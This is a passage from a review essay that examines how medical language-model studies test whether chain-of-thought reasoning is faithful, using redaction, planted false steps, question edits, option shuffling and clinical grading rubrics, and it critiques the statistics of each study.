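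About one redaction in ten changed the answer. Because Rescue was higher than Damage for all three models, Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps "improved predictions more often than it harmed them". But accuracy fell for all three models, and working through ChatGPT's figures shows why. Call Damage D and Rescue R. ChatGPT got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, its accuracy after redaction was 0.90, and its net flip was −0.28:

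0.92 × (1 − D) + 0.08 × R = 0.90

D − R = −0.28

Solving these gives D ≈ 0.05 and R ≈ 0.33, close to the published rates. Redaction therefore lost 5% of the 92 right answers (about 4.6) and corrected 33% of the 8 wrong ones (about 2.6), so accuracy fell by two points. The net flip is negative only because the two rates are percentages of groups of very different sizes.

Rescue would probably exceed Damage even if the redactions had no effect. The models ran at their default settings, under which the same question can get different answers on different attempts. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and its first answer is wrong, asking again will "rescue" it half the time. The questions a model gets wrong are likely to include many like this, whereas it would usually repeat a right answer. Asking each question several times without redactions would have shown how much of the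 Rescue rate comes from this variation, but the study reports no such control.

The uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for ChatGPT's net flip runs from −0.54 to −0.02, and the intervals for Claude and Gemini include zero.

Afolabi and colleagues treat a negative net flip as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, not as proof. They acknowledge that the redaction marker may itself disturb the model, but cite earlier work suggesting this effect is small. They also note that hiding one piece of evidence at a time misses steps that matter only in combination, so their estimate of how much the steps matter is a minimum.

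### The model can still see the question

In all these tests, the model still has most or all of the question. If it can solve the question again, its answer will stay the same when the chain is damaged, whether or not it used the chain the first time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a direct route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain. It also distinguishes between a chain that contains enough information to reach the answer and a chain that the model uses. A reader can judge from the text whether the information is sufficient, but finding out whether the model used it requires an experiment.

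Redundant reasoning causes the same problem. Suppose a chain about the silver-haired boy mentions his hair in one step and the vacuoles in another, and either clue is enough for the model to choose Chediak-Higashi. Deleting either step alone will not change the answer, even if the model used both.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model could recover its answer by solving the question again. They think this supports their conclusion, because a model that can reach the answer without the chain isn't driven by it. They also argue that three different tests lead to the same conclusion: the chain edits, the comparison with direct answers, and the Chain-Decoupling Rate, which comes from editing the question. They claim only that the chains are decorative, not that they are unfaithful.

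The first two tests are less independent than this suggests, because a model that does as well without a chain as with one will naturally do well with a damaged chain too. Doing well without a chain also doesn't show that the model didn't use the chain when it had one, just as someone who can add two numbers in their head may still have used the sum they wrote down.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tries to answer the redundancy objection with a calculation. The study deletes one of the model's own steps, shows the model the question and the remaining steps, and asks for the answer. On MedQA, this changed the answer 1.7% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper argues that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, deleting a step should change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative,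 deleting a step changed its answer only 0.1% of the time, which would supposedly require at least 1,000 routes. The paper treats that number as absurd and concludes that the steps must be decorative.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because two routes to the answer are enough to produce a rate near zero. If either route is enough on its own and they share no steps, deleting any single step breaks at most one of them, and the model can still use the other. One of the routes may go directly from the question to the answer.

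### Putting a false step into the chain

Another approach is to add an error and see whether the model follows it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They replaced one step with a false version, removed everything after it, and had the model continue.

They prefer to have the model continue from the error rather than show it the whole corrupted chain and ask for the answer in a new message, because the model is more likely to start again from the question when it gets a new message. It may still do so when continuing from the error.

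On general knowledge questions from MMLU, they used five kinds of false step. The table shows how often each led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer:

| False step | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Declares a wrong option correct | 31.0% |
| Rules out the right option | 26.4% |
| Reverses a conclusion | 24.5% |
| Draws a misleading analogy | 20.5% |
| Contradicts a fact | 8.5% |

The overall rate was 18.4% for MMLU's clinical knowledge questions and 25.0% for anatomy. The rate generally rose as the subjects got harder for the model, from 7.5% in high-school psychology (93% accuracy) to more than 50% in college mathematics (36% accuracy). Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma and followed the errors more often, giving wrong answers 62.8% of the time across MMLU.

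Xu and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each lost only 0.7 points of accuracy. That result isn't directly comparable with Jia and Mu's, because Jia and Mu counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so wrong answers that became right could not offset new errors. The edits were also very different. Xu and colleagues changed some numbers but mostly removed, rearranged or padded the steps, which leaves a model free to work out the answer again, whereas a plainly false step can lead it to a different answer. The small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that these models answer independently of their written steps.

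A model that follows a false step is not always reasoning from it. A step that declares an option correct is much like a hint in the prompt, and the model may just defer to it. A step that contradicts a fact is closer to a real clinical error, such as misreading a potassium level, and this type misled Gemma least often.

The link with difficulty agrees with earlier research. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Jia and Mu did not test larger models, but if the link holds for them, examination questions that are easy for a model will make its answers seem less dependent on the written steps than they would on difficult cases.

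Models also recover from errors they make themselves. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, Yadav, Maughan and Subbian (2025) asked three models to classify intensive-care stays by the kinds of breathing support the patient received, and in what order. They read responses that had reached the right classification and found that some contained a "restoration error", a faulty step that the model later corrected without acknowledging it. Even when the prompt asked only for an answer, they found restoration errors in 6 of 100 reasoning traces from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. An answer may therefore be right even if its trace contains an error, though the error is still a reason to check the answer.

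### What this means for reasoning models

The two reasoning models in Xu and colleagues' study were HuatuoGPT-o1, which was trained on medical reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Editing their chains improved their accuracy by 1.2 and 0.5 points. Xu and colleagues think the models' longer traces may be narration written after the models have settled on an answer.

But training may also have taught these models to check their work. If a model notices a missing or wrong step and repairs it in the chain, its accuracy will hold up, so accuracy after an edit can't show whether the model repaired the chain or ignored it.

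Jia and Mu tried to distinguish correcting the planted error from ignoring it by using Claude Haiku to classify the continuations in which the model avoided the error. For Gemma, the share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded Haiku's instructions. Two human annotators agreed on 97.4% of a sample, and they judged that many of the continuations Haiku had classified as corrections ignored the error.

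The rate of wrong final answers is a more reliable measure because it doesn't depend on that judgement. On MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer after only 2.7% of false steps, compared with 22.3% for Gemma. However, Jia and Mu planted the errors in the steps that DeepSeek wrote after its reasoning trace. DeepSeek could already have worked out the answer by then, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the error were in the trace.

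*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that reasoning models depended on their steps more than other models did, but its medical results are hard to interpret:

| Model | Answers changed by deleting a step (MedQA) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 93.4% |
| o4-mini | 24.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 73.2% | 26.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89% on MedQA questions in Afolabi and colleagues' study, so its accuracy of 41.6% in this test suggests that something went wrong. According to the paper, however, the model really did reach wrong conclusions. Nemotron's accuracy was close to chance. A model with unstable answers will often change them when asked again, and this test would count those changes as dependence on the deleted step.

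The o4-mini results are also strange. On the five non-medical tasks, the model gave its original answer no more than 2% of the time when it saw the question and one of its own steps, even though a model this capable should be able to solve a school mathematics problem from the question alone. Blank or unreadable replies could produce the same figures and would make the deleted steps look essential.

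There is better evidence that reasoning models use at least part of their traces. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) stopped traces early and altered numbers in them, in three families of reasoning models on four reasoning benchmarks. It found that the probability of the final answer often becomes nearly fixed after one particular step, which it calls the commitment boundary. Steps before the boundary affected the answer, while later steps had almost no effect. Models often made a tentative guess before the boundary and later revised it.

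If the same is true of clinical questions, a mistake matters more before the boundary than after it. Misreading a potassium level early in a trace could change the treatment a model recommends, while the same mistake in a closing summary probably would not. The researchers could locate the boundary from the model's internal activations, which a doctor or patient reading the trace cannot see.

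## How reasoning and answers respond to edits of the question

A model that receives a damaged chain of thought can still solve the problem from the original question. If researchers edit the question instead, the model has to work from the edited version. Some edits change the clinical evidence, for example by turning a mild symptom into a severe one, and a sound chain of thought should usually reflect them. Other edits change only the wording or layout, and the answer should stay the same.

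### Changing the clinical evidence

In one question, Xu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The model wrote that acetazolamide prevents altitude sickness and chose it, which is correct. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". In its new chain, the model described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed the treatment for the acute illness, and chose acetazolamide again.

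Acute mountain sickness affects people who climb too fast, while chronic mountain sickness develops in people who have lived at altitude for years. Acetazolamide is still the best of the four options because doctors have used it for the chronic illness too. The answer to the edited question is therefore defensible, but its chain of thought is still about the acute illness, which is no longer in the question.

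The researchers' software makes six kinds of edit, and the model answers each edited question from scratch. The last column shows how often the answer flipped in the five general-purpose open-weight models, from the steadiest model to the least steady:

| Edit | What the software does | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fact removal | Deletes one sentence, but never either of the last two | 33–48% |
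| Irrelevant fact | Adds a sentence, such as one about a cousin's recent travel | 17–34% |
| Negation | Turns "reports" into "does not report" | 10–24% |
| Age or sex | Makes an adult a child or an old person, or swaps male and female | 5–19% |
| Severity | Swaps mild with severe, or acute with chronic | 4–13% |
| Time | Turns "two weeks" into "two years" (rarely possible) | 0–20% |

Removing a fact had the largest effect, which may be appropriate if the deleted sentence contained the decisive finding. In all five models, adding an irrelevant sentence flipped more answers than reversing severity did, which is harder to defend. However, the two rates come from different sets of questions, because any question can take an extra sentence but only about 14% contain a severity word that the software can reverse.

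### The Chain-Decoupling Rate

For the age or sex, negation and severity edits, Xu and colleagues also checked whether the new chain mentioned the changed fact. They did this for the 11 open-weight models, with 965 edits per model. They had stored only the final answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could not include those models. Each edit falls into one of four cells:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer flipped |
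|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention the change | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR) is the bottom-left cell:

CDR = edits that the chain does not register and that leave the answer unchanged ÷ all edits

The chain mentioned the edit in only 10.5% of cases, and in 2.9% it mentioned the edit and the answer flipped.

CDR was 94% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51% for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. A low rate is not necessarily good. DeepSeek flipped its answer without mentioning the edit 36% of the time, and Meditron, which had the lowest CDR at 26%, did so more than half the time. BioMistral's CDR of 96% may reflect the length of its chains, which averaged about 21 words and left little room to mention anything.

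The flips may be more revealing than CDR. These models always picked the most likely next token, so when an answer flipped, the edit must have caused it. Yet the chain mentioned the edit in only about 15% of those cases (2.9 out of 19.5). That looks like unfaithful reasoning, because the chain left out something that had changed the answer. However, some of the flips probably reflect general instability, as when Mistral and Llama changed their answers after a harmless paraphrase, and no explanation could give a good clinical reason for those.

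### Whether the chain should have mentioned the edit

CDR can count an explanation as decoupled for ignoring an edited fact, even when that fact doesn't bear on the answer. Suppose an edit changed the silver-haired boy with Chediak-Higashi syndrome to a girl. The disorder affects both sexes, so the diagnosis would stay the same, and a good explanation could discuss the hair and the vacuoles without mentioning the child's sex.

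This may have happened often, because the rates at which each edit was possible imply that more than half of the edits behind CDR changed age or sex.

Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions without knowing which model had answered them. In 98.5% of cases, neither thought the edit had clearly changed the right answer. Xu and colleagues cite this as evidence that keeping the original answer was usually acceptable, so answer flips alone are a poor test of medical reasoning. But this finding also strengthens the objection, because a chain of thought can often reasonably omit an edit that doesn't change the right answer.

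The 98.5% includes cases that one or both clinicians called ambiguous. They agreed that the answer had definitely not changed in only 60.4% of cases. They also disagreed about whether the edited questions made sense, with the stricter clinician calling 26.9% of them invalid and the more lenient one 5.6%. The age edit can turn any patient between 18 and 60 into a five-year-old, even one who has smoked for 20 years, and it is not obvious how a good chain of thought should handle such a case.

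Xu and colleagues reply that a faithful chain should reflect a clinical change even when the answer stays the same. They also address the concern that their software missed chains that mentioned an edit in different words. The software searches for the new word or, for negations, any phrase such as "does not". One of the researchers checked 122 clear cases and found that about half of the mentions the software had counted were false, usually because the chain contained an unrelated negation. The researchers then had Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models under test, judge whether each chain's reasoning used the edit. This gave a CDR of 74.3%, close to the original 72.9%.

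The re-scoring addresses the concern about paraphrase, but it can't identify chains that correctly left out an irrelevant fact. Xu and colleagues rely on their chain edits and their comparison with direct answers to identify those chains, but a model that solves the question directly can do well on both.

The mountain sickness chain is stronger evidence than most of the 72.9% because it replaced "chronic" with the original word rather than just omitting it. CDR combines errors like this with reasonable omissions. Counting the chains that assert the original fact after an edit has changed it would separate the two.

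### How many flips were harmful

The clinicians also judged whether the new answer could harm a patient in 75 cases where an edit had flipped the answer. One judged 17.3% of the new answers potentially harmful and the other 33.3%. They agreed that ten (13.3%) were potentially harmful. Xu and colleagues give the example of a sepsis-like illness that the model reclassified as non-urgent after a change to the patient's age or sex.

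These percentages are shares of flips, not of all edits. About one in five of the edits used to calculate CDR flipped the answer, so if the 13.3% applied to all those flips, between two and three edits in 100 would produce a change that both clinicians considered harmful. This estimate is rough because the reviewed sample had a different mix of edits and models.

Xu and colleagues had hoped to measure danger with an automatic score based on words such as "sepsis", "stroke" and "cancer" in the answers. The score detected a hazard in only two of the 75 flips. Many harmful flips were bad treatment choices, where the options did not name a dangerous disease.

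### Edits that change the diagnosis

If an edit makes a different diagnosis correct, a model should change its answer. To test this, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases in *MedEinst*, covering 49 diseases. They chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally probable, then had a language model replace the findings that pointed to one with findings that pointed to the other. Everything else stayed the same. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%.

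The name refers to the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar solution when a problem has changed. The researchers measure it with the Bias Trap Rate:

Bias Trap Rate = pairs where the model diagnosed the first case correctly and gave the same diagnosis for the second ÷ pairs where it diagnosed the first case correctly

Some of the 17 systems tested had high accuracy on the first cases but also high trap rates. The researchers also read the reasoning behind the errors. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, the explanation ignored the key symptom. In the rest, it mentioned the symptom but analysed it too little or explained it away. A chain can therefore mention a finding without using it properly, and CDR would still count that chain as having registered the edit.

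*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 pairs of cases, written by hand, about pregnancy, birth and childhood illness. Each case is in the patient's or parent's own words. In one, a mother says her ten-day-old baby is refusing to eat. The second case in each pair changes only the details needed to make a different diagnosis correct.

| Model | First case right | Second case wrong, when the first was right | Both right |
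|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |

Even the better models failed the second case about a quarter of the time after getting the first one right. Adewuyi and colleagues describe the problem as fixation on the first diagnosis. But they count any wrong answer to the second case, including a new wrong diagnosis, and their results suggest that many of these failures are ordinary errors. They report a full breakdown for GPT-4o when it could search medical reference texts. It got the second case wrong in 60 of the 167 pairs where it got the first right (35.9%) and in 18 of the 50 where it got the first wrong (36.0%).

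Two unrelated questions of the same difficulty would give the same pattern, so the gap between the first and last columns of the table does not measure fixation. Some gap is inevitable when a model has to get two questions right instead of one. Fixation may still have played a part, because a model that finds a topic hard should tend to fail both cases, and fixation could be offsetting that tendency.

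MamaBench scores only the answers. Combining hand-written pairs like these with a count of how often the chain reflects the decisive detail would address the main objection to CDR, but nobody has done this yet.

### Changing the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) also made this kind of edit to medical images in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research study. They took 40 illustrated questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and replaced each picture with one that matched a wrong option, so that this option became correct, but left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

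Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on associations between pictures and answers that they learned in training. Even so, both models got about half of the altered questions right, well above the 20% expected from guessing, so they must often have used the new picture. The researchers acknowledge that some of the replacement images may have been harder to interpret. They told the models to give only the chosen option, so the test did not assess written reasoning.

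*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) examines how six models explain their answers to questions about chest X-rays when the images and accompanying text are altered. It scores the explanations on clinical fidelity, causal attribution (whether the explanation identifies what influenced the answer) and how well calibrated the expressed confidence is. Changes to the text affected the explanations more than changes to the image. A model could acknowledge an inserted cue and still give an explanation poorly grounded in the image.

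Some open-source models matched the proprietary ones on accuracy but not on attribution, where they scored 1.4% against 25.0%. The gap on fidelity was much smaller, at 31.7% against 36.1%. Moll and colleagues compared the automated scores with radiologists' judgements in a four-reader study. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for fidelity and only 0.09 for confidence. The attribution result is therefore the most reliable of the three, and even the proprietary models scored poorly on attribution.

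### Tone, sex and format

Patients describe the same problem in very different ways, and a good adviser should see past the differences. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared how models and people cope with this. They used 800 versions of clinical cases, with three kinds of edit:

- swapping the patient's gender or removing all signs of it
- making the patient sound unsure ("kind of", "maybe") or more expressive ("wow", "really")
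- turning the case into a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, or into a summary of that conversation

The study excluded conditions that depend on sex, such as prostate cancer. Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in to be seen, and whether the patient should have a test or referral. The models were GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, all of which are now old.

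The models almost never recommended staying at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals, while the students varied their advice much more. Gourabathina and colleagues also report that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one:

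MI = Σ P(a, b) × log₂ [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Here a is the answer before the edit, b is the answer after it, and the sum covers all four yes/no combinations. The students had higher values, which the researchers interpreted as more stable decisions.

Mutual information is always low when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that recommends home care in one case out of 50 and never changes its answer after an edit would score only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends home care in 40% of cases and changes 10% of all decisions after the edits, half in each direction, would score 0.51 bits. The student would appear more than three times as stable, although only the student changed any answers. Because the models' answers were so lopsided, the result does not show that they were more sensitive to gender or tone. Counting changed answers would be a better test.

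For the format edits, the researchers did count changes, and the students' answers changed more. When students read an AI-written summary instead of the original case, they recommended home care over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer tests and referrals. Different students read each version, and they often disagreed with one another, so some of the individual changes reflect differences between people, but those differences can't easily explain why the advice shifted in one direction. The summaries may have omitted or understated symptoms, which would be a concern for any clinic where doctors read AI summaries instead of the full history.

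In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each of 150 MedQA questions, using three ethnic groups and both sexes. The six models' answers changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question (20.3%). MedGemma 27B had the lowest rate, at 16.0%.

That figure probably overstates demographic bias. The software assumed an age of 45 unless the question opened with a different age, so a case about a newborn might begin with a 45-year-old man. In one published example, the phrase precedes a question about statistics. The figure also includes any answers that changed through ordinary variation between attempts. Xu and colleagues made a cleaner edit by changing the age and sex already in the question, and each model's accuracy on MedQA varied by only 1 to 7 points between versions. The two results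 don't conflict, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out when measuring accuracy.

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also asked the models to write the edits themselves. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular wrong option correct, and then answer the new question. MedGemma succeeded on a question about the heparin dose for a 50-kilogram patient. It changed the weight to 100 kilograms, which doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units and made the target option correct. GPT-4o mini failed on a case of bowel disease because it changed the patient from a man to a woman, which didn't affect the answer.

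Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded (25.3%), though MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts. A model that can't identify which fact would change its answer may not understand why the answer is right. But the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions no small, realistic change could have made that option correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, judged the plausibility of most of the edits, including many of its own. MedGemma judged the rest, and no clinician checked any of the edits.

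### Rewording

Studies of plain rewording are mostly old or hard to interpret. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which GPT-4 handled misspellings and synonyms well. In Alkaeed's own tests on MedMCQA, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several medical models tolerated changed words better than changed sentence structure. However, the software that picked the synonyms sometimes changed the meaning, as when it replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope".

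*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested the newer models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. It reports that emotional wording cut GPT-5's score on the study's own scale from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest fall among the four. But rewording rarely changed which problem the models judged most urgent, and all four had the same flip rate on that test, 5.1%. So a model may judge urgency reliably while the rest of its answer varies with the patient's tone.

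### When the right answer is "none of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and left the patient cases unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 with step-by-step prompting.

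All six did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, a loss of 8.8 points. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29, a loss of 38.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points. (The article's text and table disagree about which of those three lost how much.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that the edits should not affect a model that reasons through a case, because the clinical facts are the same. They think the losses suggest that the models had been matching familiar questions to familiar answers.

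But the edit also makes the question harder. Exam questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, and a candidate can answer by finding the best option on the list. In the article's example, the correct option was "Reassurance" before the edit. Without it, the candidate has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, which is harder than deciding that each is worse than reassurance.

People also do worse on questions when "none of the above" is the correct answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which this change lowered students' average score from 0.614 to 0.418. That drop of about 20 points is in the middle of the range that Bedi and colleagues found for models. The students took a different test, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, but their lower scores don't show that they weren't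 reasoning at all.

Tam and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 28 models with general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and scores fell by 30% to 50%. They fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem first and then see that it isn't on the list, whereas in other subjects it has to compare the options. This may also be why scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' study. These models may have been more likely to reach a diagnosis before turning to the options.

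*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) gives a similar explanation in its title. In its tests on MMLU and MedMCQA, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose "none of the above" correctly more than 48.5% of the time.

Training can change this behavior. Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on example questions with a "none of the above" option, and its accuracy when that option was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, so the gain did not come simply from learning more facts. However, the model also began to choose "none of the above" too often, and its accuracy when that option was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

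Bedi and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that models struggle to reject every option in a list, which would matter if a doctor gave a model a shortlist of diagnoses that left out the right one. The result is weak evidence of pattern matching. A better test of pattern matching would ask for the answer in free text before showing any options. A model that wrote "reassurance" and then picked an unnecessary scan would have given the right answer at first and failed because of the format.

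### The order of the options

Two of the studies seem to disagree about whether models choose an option because of its position. Afolabi and colleagues found that position had almost no effect in ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini lost 38.8 points when they shuffled the options.

Afolabi and colleagues kept the answer options in their original order and showed each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, to test whether it would then favour B. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. This shows that strong models don't copy a pattern from three examples, but the test didn't measure how they respond when the options are reordered.

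Xu and colleagues reordered the answer options once for each of 600 questions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%, and it picked the same answer content in both orders only 39.3% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

Other studies of reordering have found much smaller losses. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) shuffled the answer options in six sets of questions, and the average accuracy of DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-7B changed by less than a point. *Medmarks* (2026), which covers 61 models, found that order affects some frontier models but generally affects small ones more. On one small set of questions, Grok 4's accuracy varied by 11 points between shuffled runs but by 2 points when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 5 and 3, so most of its variation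 was not due to order.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that small models changed 25% to 30% of their LSAT answers when the answer options were shuffled, but gained about as many right answers as they lost. Frontier models changed between 0.5% and 6.2%. In medicine, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-4B gave the same answer across five option orders for only 23.4% of questions.

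"Position bias" can mean that a model often changes its choice when the answer options are reordered, or that those changes favour a particular letter. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) separates the two. Across 41 versions of small models, how often choices changed depended on the model's accuracy and certainty, while the direction of the changes depended on its built-in preference for certain letters. MedGemma-4B had both problems. When its prompt included worked examples, it chose A for 76% of questions, although A was right for only 32.2%.

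Uncertainty also accounts for a result from Gu and colleagues, because a model has less need to rely on the position of the options when it has the evidence to answer. They shuffled the options for 175 questions that clinicians thought impossible to answer without the picture. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 6 points lower after the shuffle when the picture was withheld, but slightly higher when it was supplied.

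None of this explains why GPT-4o-mini, which was right 77% of the time, lost 38.8 points when the answer options were shuffled. The loss is especially strange because the model was among the steadiest in the rest of Xu and colleagues' study, where other edits flipped about 5% of its answers or fewer. A scoring mistake could produce a similar loss. After a shuffle, the scoring script has to convert the chosen letter back to the original order. If it applied the shuffle a second time instead of reversing it, it would credit a perfectly consistent model with the option it chose only about half the time, and a score of 77% would drop to about 42%. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and GPT-4o-mini may really be that sensitive. But the test covered only one model and one shuffle per question, so its result should carry little weight until someone repeats it.

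## Errors of clinical judgement inside the reasoning

A chain of thought is also a clinical argument, so a doctor can check whether it uses the right findings, considers the right alternatives and draws conclusions that the evidence supports, even if it did not produce the model's answer. These checks matter because a clinician or patient may act on the argument itself, for example by ordering a test it recommends.

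### How researchers score written reasoning

Medical teachers had this problem first, because they grade the notes that trainees write. R-IDEA is a ten-point scale for the reasoning in a hospital admission note, and researchers now apply it to language models:

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | Pulling the findings together into a coherent account |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Listing and ranking the plausible diagnoses |
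| Explanation | 0–2 | Linking the findings to the diagnoses |
| Alternatives | 0–2 | Weighing competing diagnoses and contrary evidence |

A score of 6 or more on R-IDEA counts as high-quality reasoning. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.84 for R-IDEA, where 1 means that raters' scores match perfectly. The original IDEA scale's reliability was 0.53 to 0.64. Both figures are for text written by people, and Jiang and colleagues consider the scale's reliability for language models unproven.

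Other tests compare a model's reasoning with a reference. MedR-Bench has 1,453 patient cases with reasoning taken from published case reports, and it scores whether a model's steps are correct, add anything and cover the reference. According to Jiang and colleagues, the steps models gave were mostly accurate, but the models often left out critical ones. MedThink-Bench has 500 questions with rationales written by experts, and a model judge checks how many of the experts' points appear in the model's reasoning. The judge's scores correlate at 0.87 with those of human experts.

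A high correlation doesn't make a judge accurate. A judge that gave every response one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. Raw agreement can mislead too, because two raters who give nearly everything top marks will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

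In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) had two physicians grade the diagnostic tests that OpenAI's o1-preview proposed. The physicians agreed on 113 of 130 cases (87%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. They had rated most of the tests as exactly right, so chance would have produced about 82% agreement. Jiang and colleagues cite a non-medical audit of 21 models used as judges, in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa.

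### A good rationale for somebody else's decision

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, compared a model judge with specialists. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the records of 200 fertility patients, together with the treatment plans that the patients' doctors had already chosen, and asked it to write the reasoning that led to each plan. Some prompts included examples of good reasoning. Two fertility specialists and GPT-4o then scored the results out of 5. These are the scores for clinical accuracy:

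| Examples in the prompt | Specialists | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| Five brief ones, picked at random | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Six detailed ones, picked by physicians | 4.18 | 3.98 |

The specialists saw a clear improvement with the detailed examples, while GPT-4o scored almost everything a 4. In one case, both partners carried a harmful gene variant, and their embryos needed genetic testing. That test requires the clinic to inject a single sperm into each egg, to avoid contamination with other DNA. Without the detailed examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that conventional IVF would be enough because the man's semen was normal.

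The study also shows why a complete and correct rationale can be unfaithful. With the detailed examples, the specialists gave the reasoning 4.56 for coherence and 4.66 for its use of the patient's information. But the doctors had chosen the treatment plans before the model wrote anything, so the reasoning did not produce them. The same text would have earned the same marks if the model had worked out the plans itself. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, therefore treat a score as a judgement of the response alone. Their rubric covers seven areas, including uncertainty and safety, but they have not yet tested it.

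### A wrong diagnosis, step by step

In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 MedQA questions. The model answered 93 correctly, and a clinician reviewed its reasoning on the other seven.

One question was about a three-week-old baby with normal prenatal scans who was vomiting green bile. The right answer, option A, was abnormal migration of the ventral pancreatic bud, which can leave a ring of pancreas that squeezes the duodenum, the first part of the bowel. Option B was duodenal atresia, a complete failure of the duodenum to open.

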